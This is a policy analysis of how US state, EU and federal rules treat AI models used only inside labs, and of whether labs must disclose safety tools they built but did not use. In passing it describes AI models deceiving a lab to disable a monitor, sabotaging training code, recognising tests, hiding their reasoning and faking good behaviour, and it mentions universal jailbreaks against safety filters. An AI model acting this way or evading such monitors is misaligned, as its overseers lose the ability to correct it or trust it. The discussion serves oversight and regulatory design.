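*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the California, New York and EU rules, and one federal bill, treat models that a company uses only internally. It identifies three gaps: it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover, reviews come at set points while models keep changing, and regulators don't have enough information to know what to ask about. The paper was written before Illinois passed its law, but most of the analysis also applies there because Illinois copied the relevant wording.

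The state laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally," but none of them defines "extensively." It could depend on how many employees use a model, how much computing power they devote to it, or whether the company relies on its work. A lab could let a few hundred researchers use a new model for months and call this testing rather than extensive use.

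This ambiguity probably matters less than it seems, because a company's three-monthly summaries must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The weakness is that a company that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarise. Skipping the assessment might break the company's own framework, but the state would have trouble finding out.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal models. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model "on the market", which sounds like a sale. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a model counts as on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. They conclude that most models in serious internal use in the EU would be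 covered, though nobody has tested this.

But the same recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this exempts its AI research assistants. The Commission could reply that a model which writes most of the code for the next product is essential to providing it. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a lab has a reasonable excuse for waiting until release to submit a Model Report.

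The second gap is timing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, training it further and giving it access to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU asks for an updated Model Report when a model's abilities change materially, which is better than a fixed date, but the company still judges what is material.

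METR estimates that Anthropic's models gain 8 to 9 AECI points in three months, compared with an average gap of about 5 points between the company's internal and public models. A regulator that learned about models only from these summaries could therefore be further behind the lab's internal models than the public usually is.

The third gap seems the most serious. Regulators can learn about a released model from customers, journalists, researchers and competitors, but they have none of these sources for an internal model. New York and Illinois will have lists of large developers, but not of their models, and a regulator can't ask for documents about a model it doesn't know exists. The summaries are also hard to check because they don't have to include the underlying test results.

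Employees can fill some of this gap. California and Illinois protect staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger. Kodama and Chen add that older state law protects any employee in California who reports a breach of SB 53. But these reports depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career, so they are a poor way to learn about a lab's ordinary work.

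Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. That would fit the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. Another option is to require a report once a lab has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This would be easier to measure, but a lab could run a harmless model a great deal or a dangerous one very little.

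### Unused safety tools

None of these laws requires a lab to list the safety tools it has built but not used. The American frameworks cover the measures a company applies against catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without mentioning one it decided not to apply. OpenAI's watermark would also fall outside them because it was meant to expose cheating and propaganda, not to prevent catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The marking rules in the EU and California don't require companies to report watermarks they shelved either.

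All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A lab with a working monitor for sabotage by its AI agents would risk a fine if it told regulators that no such monitor was possible, but probably not if it just didn't mention the monitor.

The EU comes closer to requiring labs to disclose unused safety tools. A Model Report must describe every safety measure in place, the limitations of each, and any new measures the company intends to use for future versions. These categories don't cover a tool the company has no plans to use. However, the Code also says that adequate protection will often require at least the state of the art, so the AI Office could argue that a lab has fallen short if it has a better tool that it does not use. The Office has the power to demand documents, but it would first have to suspect that the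 tool existed.

New York may offer the easiest way to change this. Section 1429 of RAISE allows the state's new office to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this provision to ask large developers for a list of finished but unused tools, without waiting for the legislature. A company might object that the wording doesn't let the office impose requirements. The office would also have to stay within the Act's focus on catastrophic risk, so it could more easily ask about a sabotage monitor than about a text watermark.

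### Federal agreements and bills

At the federal level, disclosure is formally voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. The center can test models itself, which no state agency does under the new laws. But a lab can decline to sign, and the agreements concern models headed for release.

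An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice the government has been more forceful. That month it imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A lab may therefore have to tell federal officials a good deal about an upcoming model without outsiders knowing what it disclosed.

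Bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper found a large gap in the bill. Its main penalty is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would not deter a company that never planned to release the model. Under the *Frontier Act*, a House bill, licensed outside assessors would review how "very large" developers manage catastrophic risk.

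A federal law could override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and asked advisers to draft legislation to pre-empt them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a testing agreement with strict secrecy terms might limit what a lab has to tell the state.

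Even without pre-emption, the states can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. In California and New York, labs would still owe internal-use summaries. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If Congress replaced the state laws with a purely voluntary scheme, American law would no longer explicitly require labs to report regularly on internal models.

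### A model used from January and released in June

Suppose a large lab has offices in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It gives its staff a new model on 11 January 2027 and releases it everywhere on 14 June. The state laws require summaries every three months but don't set dates, so assume the lab sends them at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2027 | What the lab owes | Who receives it |
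|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Disclosure statement about the company | New York and Illinois |
| 11 January | Nothing new | Nobody |
| 31 March | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Agencies in all three states, in confidence |
| 15 May | Access to the model, at the earliest and if the lab agrees | US government |
| 31 May | Confirmed framework, at the latest | EU AI Office, within five business days |
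| 14 June | Transparency report | The public |
| 14 June | Model Report | EU AI Office |
| 30 June | Second internal-use summary | Agencies in all three states, in confidence |

In California, the lab's published framework already applies on 11 January. If the lab considers the planned use extensive, it has to review the model's risks as the framework describes, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. The Office of Emergency Services receives its first summary 79 days later. The summary might not name the new model, since the Act doesn't specify what it must contain. The public learns about the model on 14 June, after staff have used it for 154 days.

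The dates are the same under New York law because the lab has staff there. If it had run and used the model only in California until June, it could have argued that New York law didn't require it to disclose anything in March.

Illinois receives the same summary in March and the same public report in June, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The lab does not need an auditor in 2027 but must hire one during 2028, so the first audit report could appear more than a year after the model's release.

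In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the lab to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. For a model this large, that would happen during training in 2026, so the AI Office would know about the model well before any American state. The lab must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notice, and in any case by 31 May, two weeks before release. The full Model Report is due on the release date, 14 June. If the AI Office believes the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can submit an interim version and send the rest by 5 July. The report would also show how the lab had used the model since January. But if Kwon and Casper are right about Recital 97, and the exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply, the report was due five months earlier, when staff in the EU started using the model.

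An incident would change the dates. If the lab discovered on 1 March that the model had deceived it to disable a monitor, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. The EU deadlines would apply only if the deception also caused one of the harms on the EU's list, such as a serious security breach.

If the lab instead cancelled the release in May and kept the model for its own researchers, it would never have to publish a transparency report in any of the three states. It would keep sending confidential summaries every three months. Whether it had to give the EU a Model Report would depend on how Recital 97 is interpreted, which is unsettled.

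## The case for leaving disclosure to the companies

In 2025 Google's AI lab, DeepMind, made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported the change, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer, a network design, in 2017, and almost every large language model uses it, including the ones behind ChatGPT.

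The trade groups that fought California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also wanted companies to decide what to reveal. *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter signed by the trade group Chamber of Progress, the think tank R Street and seven others, favored "industry best practices", safety research and enforcing existing laws against misuse. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, a campaign page, argues that many developers already follow internal safety protocols and work with outside researchers, so a law would only add bureaucracy. These groups were opposing earlier, stricter bills than the ones that became law.

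People who favor leaving disclosure to the companies, along with scholars who model AI races, worry that rivals will copy what a lab discloses and that news of a rival's progress will make labs hurry. They also worry that labs will stop looking for problems they would have to report, and that paperwork will take up safety researchers' time.

### Copying

A lab pays for research partly because the results give it an advantage over its rivals. If it has to disclose them, rivals can get the same results for much less, so the lab has less reason to pay for the next project. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer architecture, and the company's investors later worried that it had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

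For capabilities, the argument is a good reason to let labs keep their methods private, but a much weaker reason to let them hide what their models can do, because a rival can copy a training method from a paper but not from a test score. Some facts fall between these two cases. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that how a lab divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and that details of a model's origins could tell rivals about a new training run well before release. They suggest that labs publish only rough figures for computing power, and that they tell auditors and regulators about a model's origins first, then publish the details after a short delay.

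Safety tools are a harder case, because other labs may need to know how a tool works to benefit from it. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to build a monitor that catches sabotage by AI agents. The monitor costs $10 million to build and would save a lab $8 million by preventing incidents. If only one lab has it, that lab also wins $4 million of business from the other.

If the labs can keep the monitor secret, a lab that builds it alone gains 8 + 4 − 10 = $2 million. If both build it, each loses $2 million, but a lab that doesn't build it while its rival does loses $4 million, so both build it. If the labs have to share it and copying is free, a lab that builds it loses $2 million while its rival gains $8 million at no cost. Neither then builds it, and the public loses whatever protection the monitor would have given.

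The result changes if the monitor costs $6 million. Under secrecy, both labs build it and spend a total of $12 million on the same work. Under compulsory sharing, a lab that builds it still gains $2 million, so one lab can build it and the other can copy it.

| Cost of the monitor | If labs can keep it secret | If labs must share it |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Both build it, for $12 million in total | One builds it, for $6 million |
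| $10 million | Both build it, for $20 million in total | Neither builds it |
| $14 million | Neither builds it | Neither builds it |

More generally, let $u$ be the direct benefit of using the monitor, $e$ the extra business from being the only lab with it, and $c$ its cost. Labs that can keep it secret will build it when $c<u+e$, but labs that must share it have a reason to build it only when $c<u$. Mandatory sharing therefore stops projects that cost between $u$ and $u+e$, but prevents duplicated work on cheaper ones.

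Even a cheap project could stall, because each lab would rather let the other pay. In the $6 million case, a lab gains $2 million by building the monitor, or $8 million by waiting if the other lab builds it. If neither knows the other's plans, building and waiting are equally good for a lab when the other has a one in four chance of building. When both labs have that chance, the probability that neither builds is 0.75², or about 56%. The labs could avoid this by splitting the cost.

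A delay before sharing would help a lab recover the cost of the more expensive monitor. If the $4 million of extra business arrives evenly over two years, a lab that could keep the monitor to itself for a little over a year would break even. Six months, the length of DeepMind's embargo, wouldn't be enough.

The strength of the copying argument for safety tools depends on the size of $e$, which is probably small for many of them and may be negative. OpenAI feared that its watermark would drive customers away, so secrecy gave it no commercial reason to build one. Google released a version of its own watermark as open source, though no law required it to. The argument is weakest for a shelved tool, since a lab gains no advantage over its rivals from a tool it doesn't use. A lab could also report that a tool exists and how well it works without revealing the design, so rivals would still have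 to do most of the work themselves.

### Racing

According to the racing argument, a lab will cut corners on safety if it thinks a rival is ahead or close behind, so disclosure could make labs hurry by showing them where their rivals stand. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

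One experiment gives some support for the psychology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more money, but it carried a growing risk of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose it more often when they had fallen behind. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

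These findings came from exploratory analysis after the experiment's preregistered predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was only borderline statistically significant. Players in every version could also react to their opponents' moves. The experiment therefore suggests that bad news about a rival makes people take risks, but it doesn't show whether they would take fewer risks if they knew nothing about the rival.

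*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later theoretical paper, complicates the original result. It finds that revealing capabilities makes competitors compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may lead them to cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. The second effect is more relevant if the leading labs are as close as their public models suggest.

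A better reply is that secrecy makes it harder for labs to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both firms start level with safety, they do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever when

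$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which racing brings disaster, averaged in a way that reflects its effect on profits. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a full race, and profits would grow by about 20% a year if both firms raced. Restraint then pays if racing carries a risk of disaster of about 10% a year or more.

Each firm is still tempted to cheat by moving ahead while the other holds back. A rival that notices immediately can respond before the cheating firm gains much, but if the new capability stays hidden until release, that firm can build a larger lead first, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This has mattered more since September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for labs to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support.

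The model has limits. When the risk to the firms is low, they race regardless of what they can see. It also assumes that a hidden capability does no harm before release, which leaves out accidents inside the lab. But it shows that the effect of disclosure depends on what labs are trying to do. Disclosure may hurry a lab that is already racing if it reveals a rival's lead, but it may reassure a lab that wants to slow down and needs to know that others are doing so too.

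Charnock and colleagues recommend that when computing figures could worsen a race, labs should share them only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. That would avoid much of the danger without letting the labs decide whether to disclose. Silence does little to calm rivals either, since they hear rumours and may assume the worst. The racing argument barely applies to safety tools, because when a lab learns that its rival has a better monitor for sabotage, the natural response is to improve its own.

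### Discouraging labs from looking

A lab can report only what it knows, and it often decides which tests to run. If a bad result could bring regulators, lawsuits or embarrassing headlines, the lab has a reason not to run the test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw, and finding the flaw early would save the lab $10 million. The test is worth $2 million on average, so the lab runs it. If reporting a flaw would cost the lab $6 million, the test is worth only $800,000, so the lab skips it.

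Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary scheme in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Labs would tell the British government what their most advanced models can do and how much computing power was used to train them. In return, the government would promise to limit how it used the information, and might offer some protection from liability. They also warned that compulsory reporting could reduce the amount and quality of what labs share. A company that is legally required to report may share only the minimum its lawyers allow, even if it would have talked more freely to officials it trusted.

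This is probably the most serious of the four arguments. It applies to the state laws because a lab that skips a risk assessment has nothing to put in its summaries.

The best reply is to require labs to run the test as well as report the results. A lab then couldn't avoid reporting bad results by skipping the test, but it could still run an easy version, so someone would have to check the quality of the work. Regulators can also encourage honesty by punishing labs only for hiding flaws, not for finding them. Voluntary disclosure has the same problem, since a lab that has promised to publish its results also has a reason to avoid getting bad ones.

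The incentive is different for safety tools. If a lab must report any tool that has worked in a test on one of its models, it may avoid the final test and keep describing the tool as research. This might appeal to a lab that already expected to shelve the tool, though it would make little sense for one that hoped to use it. Requiring labs to report partial results as well would make this tactic less useful.

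### Paperwork

Safety researchers are scarce, and complying with a new law takes some of their time. Legislators also write requirements for current technology, which may be quite different two years later. According to the RAISE letter, customers might end up less safe if developers spent their time on "fixed documentation criteria that may be obviated by technological progress." Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that companies were already relying less on training models to behave well and more on outside filters and real-time monitoring, and that the market was moving faster than the bill.

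Disclosure forms can go out of date quickly. For example, Charnock and colleagues want labs to report their internal models' scores on two tests of AI research and programming, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the best models may soon do too well for the scores to mean much. A law that named these tests would need constant amendment. It could instead ask how a lab's internal models differ from its public ones and let the lab or a regulator choose suitable tests. SB 53 is already flexible in this way.

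The cost of staff time looks small. Rinehart asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how long a company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method is rough, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable. But even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer under the final law. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a lab lists its internal models and sets up a process, though they did not measure it.

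Average hours don't show when the work has to be done, however. Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that staff would have to write reports while an incident was still unfolding. It also predicted that companies would report trivial events to be safe. Under the version of SB 53 it opposed, a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights would have counted as an incident.

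Lawmakers accepted much of this. They let a company amend its first report as it learns more, and they narrowed the definition of an incident. The narrower definition reduces paperwork, but it also lets a company leave the theft of a model's weights unreported if the theft causes no harm.

Business groups also told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary. This claim is hard to accept given how much METR estimates Anthropic's models improve in three months.

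In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, a letter for the trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that requiring a company to describe how it will reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech. Hedger cited a 2024 appeals court ruling about companies forced to give opinions on the harms of their own websites. If courts agreed, a duty to report plain facts, such as test scores or a list of finished tools, would probably be legally safer than a duty to give opinions about danger.

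### What labs have disclosed by choice

Labs disclose much that no law specifically requires. Charnock and colleagues collect many examples from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, including its large improvement at cyberattacks, while still withholding the model. It also reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's behaviour before wide internal use. OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehaviour.

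Some of this openness directly improved safety. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

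In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. But they tested models that were already public, so the exercise revealed nothing about what either company was holding back.

Voluntary disclosure can include unflattering findings. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

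But under voluntary disclosure, a lab can publish late, or stop publishing, whenever disclosure becomes inconvenient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (a short version of a system card), despite earlier safety commitments to governments. It said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but had not published it a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. In August 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) covered the political reaction to Google's delay.

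People were using Gemini before they could read an important warning in its model card. Google wrote that the model had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a version in the next few months might give significant help with serious attacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the warning in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53.

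The record since January 2026 is also a poor guide to what companies would do if left alone, because SB 53 was already in force. Anthropic told California's legislators that without the law, competition might push labs to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." A company that acts alone may lose customers, as with OpenAI's watermark, and a rule that covers every company removes that disadvantage. The argument is sound, though Anthropic had an interest in making it, because it already published much of what the bill required and its rivals would have to match it.

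Voluntary disclosure has revealed the least about shelved safety tools. Most of the filters and monitors that labs have described or opened to testers are in use. The public learned from a leak that OpenAI's text watermark was ready.

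## The case for confidential reports to regulators and auditors

Most objections to compulsory disclosure are about the harm that rivals, attackers or the press would do with the information. A lab could avoid much of this harm by giving the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence and publishing only a summary.

Sixteen AI companies accepted a version of this idea at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They promised to be open with the public about how they manage risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still give more detail to trusted bodies, such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) shows how this could work for security. A company could say publicly whether it considers its defences good enough to meet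 its commitments, and privately tell the government which level it has reached on a five-level security scale defined by the research organisation RAND.

### What labs would report

Charnock and colleagues have worked out the idea in detail for models used inside labs. Their 15 questions cover any model that a lab uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems, whether or not the lab also sells it. That seems right, since a model that alters training code can do the same damage in either case. The questions fall into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

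On capabilities, a lab would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research, and where their abilities differ most, for example in cyberattacks. If an internal model is a modified version of a public one, outsiders can infer something about the safety training it received. The lab would also report what share of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to these internal-only models. A model can often do more with more computing power, so a test score may understate what it can do inside the lab. The main dangers are again copying and racing. Charnock and colleagues would limit these with rough public figures, short delays and confidential reports.

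The lab would list the kinds of work its models do and say whether they typically run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would also give the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. Rivals might learn a useful way of working from these answers, and the press might react badly to a lab that supervises its models lightly, so the public version could stay general. OpenAI has already said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of a Codex model, and a summary at that level of detail would reveal little more. In the confidential report, an auditor would see exactly which parts of the training process the models work on and how much freedom they have. A regulator could still object to what it reads, which is a reason to have the report.

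Safety mitigations include monitors, logs of what models do, and rules requiring human approval for certain actions. The lab would describe them, explain how it has tried to defeat them, and report how its models score on tests for misbehaviour. Publishing the details could help someone evade a monitor, so Charnock and colleagues would have the lab publish a broad description and send the rest through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries. They consider alignment methods less sensitive than safeguards.

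The governance questions cover forbidden uses, who has access, which behaviours the lab watches for, how staff can raise concerns, and how often the lab revises its rules. Here Charnock and colleagues worry that a lab facing public embarrassment might stop examining its own practices closely, or might point to a rival's weaker rules to defend its own. They therefore propose that reviewers keep their findings confidential. They don't weigh this against a benefit of transparency they cite elsewhere, that labs compete to be "best in class". Labs would find that hard if nobody could compare them.

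### The first four items

Charnock and colleagues would like labs to answer every question, but they give priority to four that they think offer a large benefit at little cost or risk:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
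4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

For the first three, they argue mainly that labs already do much of the work. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so telling California and New York how they monitor for problems would take little extra work. Anthropic promises in its safety policy to cover internal models that may be riskier than its public ones, and OpenAI's policy applies to internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI has also described how it monitors its coding agents. These reasons make the list easy for labs to accept, but they also mean that the list is largely based on current practice.

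The fourth item would add more information. If a model makes a mistake in training code, or sabotages it, and nobody notices, the fault can carry over into the next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The share of changes that experts review is one sign of that gap, and Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing it. They suggest that a fuller version could later count the defects reviewers find, though those numbers could raise safety concerns and may belong in private reports to regulators.

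The percentage of changes reviewed could mislead a regulator who saw nothing else. Suppose staff review 90% of 1,000 changes a month, which leaves 100 unreviewed. If AI agents then raise the number of changes to 10,000 and staff still review 90%, the reported figure stays the same, but 1,000 changes go unreviewed. Staff also have ten times as much to read, so they probably read it less carefully. A lab would also need to report the number of changes and the time staff spend reviewing them.

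### Asking labs to argue that a model is safe

A lab can answer every question truthfully without showing that its use of a model is safe. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's standard, Maheshwari and colleagues instead ask for a "safety case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The lab has to examine means, motive and opportunity both for a model that misbehaves by itself and for an employee who misuses one.

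A misbehaving model's means include the ability to recognise a test or hide its reasoning. Evidence about its motive comes from experiments in which it seems to have a chance to act unobserved. Its opportunity depends on what it can access and how well the lab watches it, so the lab would report what fraction of known bad actions its monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. For employees, the lab would report how much more they can do with the model than with public tools, how the lab vets them, and how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters. The employee section would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex.

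Maheshwari and colleagues expect that as models improve, the first safety arguments to fail will be those that say a model lacks the means to do harm. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity last longer if the lab keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. In the long run, a lab would have to rely mostly on evidence that the model lacks the motive to cause harm, which is the hardest to get because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

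A safety case is more useful to a regulator than a set of answers because the regulator can look for weak steps in the lab's argument. The lab must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. But it only has to show that internal use isn't meaningfully riskier than AI systems and other tools that are already public. As public models become more dangerous, a lab could justify more dangerous internal use without improving its safeguards.

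### When a report is due

Charnock and colleagues would require a report whenever a lab's use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The duty to report changes keeps a model that arrives just after a scheduled report from going unreported until the next one. The 90-day limit ensures that a lab still reports if it fails to notice a change or won't admit that it is significant.

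Maheshwari and colleagues propose treating a change as significant if it undermines the last safety case. The lab would then have 14 days to submit a new safety case or update the affected part. Charnock and colleagues would also make labs report new kinds of privileged work, even if the old safety case still covers the risk.

The lab in the earlier example gives its staff a new model on 11 January 2027. Suppose that on 1 March it also starts letting the model change training code without human review. The table compares the state laws with a rule that combines the 14-day and 90-day limits, assuming that each report restarts the 90 days.

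| What happens in 2027 | Summary due under state law | Report due under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January: staff start using the model | 31 March | 25 January |
| 1 March: the model can change training code without review | 31 March | 15 March |
| No significant change after that | 30 June | 13 June |

At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a lab's models would gain seven or eight AECI points in the 79 days before the first state summary, but just over one in 14 days.

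Charnock and colleagues admit that labs might rush frequent reports or fill them in badly. Maheshwari and colleagues would reduce the work by matching the depth of a report to the size of the change. A large jump in ability would call for new experiments, while a routine quarterly report could mostly confirm the previous one.

### Telling other labs

An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), would send some of this information to rival labs too. Labs would give details of training runs and planned uses only to governments, but they would also share information about risks, harms and mitigations with independent experts and other labs, including reports of "near misses" that caused no harm. To prevent free-riding, a lab would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

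Sharing reports with other labs would help when one lab finds that its monitor misses a kind of sabotage, since a regulator can't fix the other labs' monitors for them. It is harder to decide whether to share training methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Kolt and colleagues recognise that such a method belongs in both groups, but they don't say whether rivals should see it. They also suggest removing a lab's name from embarrassing reports before other labs read them, but concede that readers might guess the source from the tests it ran. There are only a handful of leading labs, so readers would often guess correctly.

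Kolt and colleagues also address the fear that labs will avoid tests whose results they would have to report. They propose "safe harbors", legal rules that would protect labs from liability for what they report, and penalties for false reports. They leave open when labs should report, which is the main thing the two 2026 proposals add.

### What the reports would show about an unused safety tool

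None of these schemes would reliably have revealed OpenAI's text watermark. Charnock and colleagues ask which mitigations are in place for internal models, and a lab can answer that fully without mentioning a tool it has shelved. Their question about how a lab's practices change over time might reveal a monitor the lab had switched off, but probably not one it had never used. The watermark was also meant for ChatGPT's public users, so questions about internal models would not cover it.

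Kolt and colleagues come closest to asking labs to disclose unused safety tools. They want labs to describe their procedures for managing risk, including cases where these "were not effective or were not adopted". But the phrase applies to organisational measures such as audits and customer screening. Technical safeguards are a separate item, without the same wording. Maheshwari and colleagues would require a lab to explain why it left out any type of evidence that the standard lists, because otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. This rule would be easy to extend to safety measures that a lab has but doesn't use, since the same reasoning applies.

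A regulator could also ask, "Which methods for reducing harm have worked in your tests on a model you sell or use, but do not yet protect all the models and users they could?" The question would have to cover public products as well as internal models. For each tool, the lab would give the test results and conditions, say where the tool runs now, and explain why it doesn't run more widely, with an estimate of any cost. It would also give the date of the first successful test, so the regulator could see how long the tool had gone without wider use, even if the lab had never formally rejected it. To keep the list short, the lab could leave out any tool it had replaced with one at least as good.

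The 90-day limit would require labs to report shelved tools even though they have no release date. OpenAI's watermark was ready by about August 2023, so OpenAI would have had to report it by about November. The regulator would have learned how much text the detector needed and what OpenAI's surveys had found, a month before EU legislators agreed on the duty to mark AI text. But a regulator bound to secrecy might not have been able to tell the legislators, and teachers would not have learned any of this.

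Confidentiality makes more sense for an unused sabotage monitor. If a lab announced that it had built one and left it off, a dishonest employee would know that nobody was watching. A model might find out too. Maheshwari and colleagues advise labs deciding what to redact from a report to consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from it. A regulator who received a confidential report could ask the lab to turn the monitor on without anyone else learning that it had been off.

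### Whether regulators could use the reports

A confidential report does little good if none of its recipients can understand it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Office has enough experts on AI agents. It notes that METR alone, whose evaluations deal almost entirely with risks from agents, has 30 staff. EU countries are also competing with the AI Office for the same people, and Germany's draft law proposes 100 full-time posts for its national body. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports a severe shortage of US federal staff with AI expertise, caused partly by low government pay. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow, because AI keeps advancing while regulators' abilities stay roughly the same.

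California's system was built around emergencies. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where labs send their internal-use summaries, alongside cyber defence advice for public bodies. Staff who deal with cyberattacks may be able to judge well how a lab protects its weights, but judging whether a model could sabotage its successor's training takes different skills.

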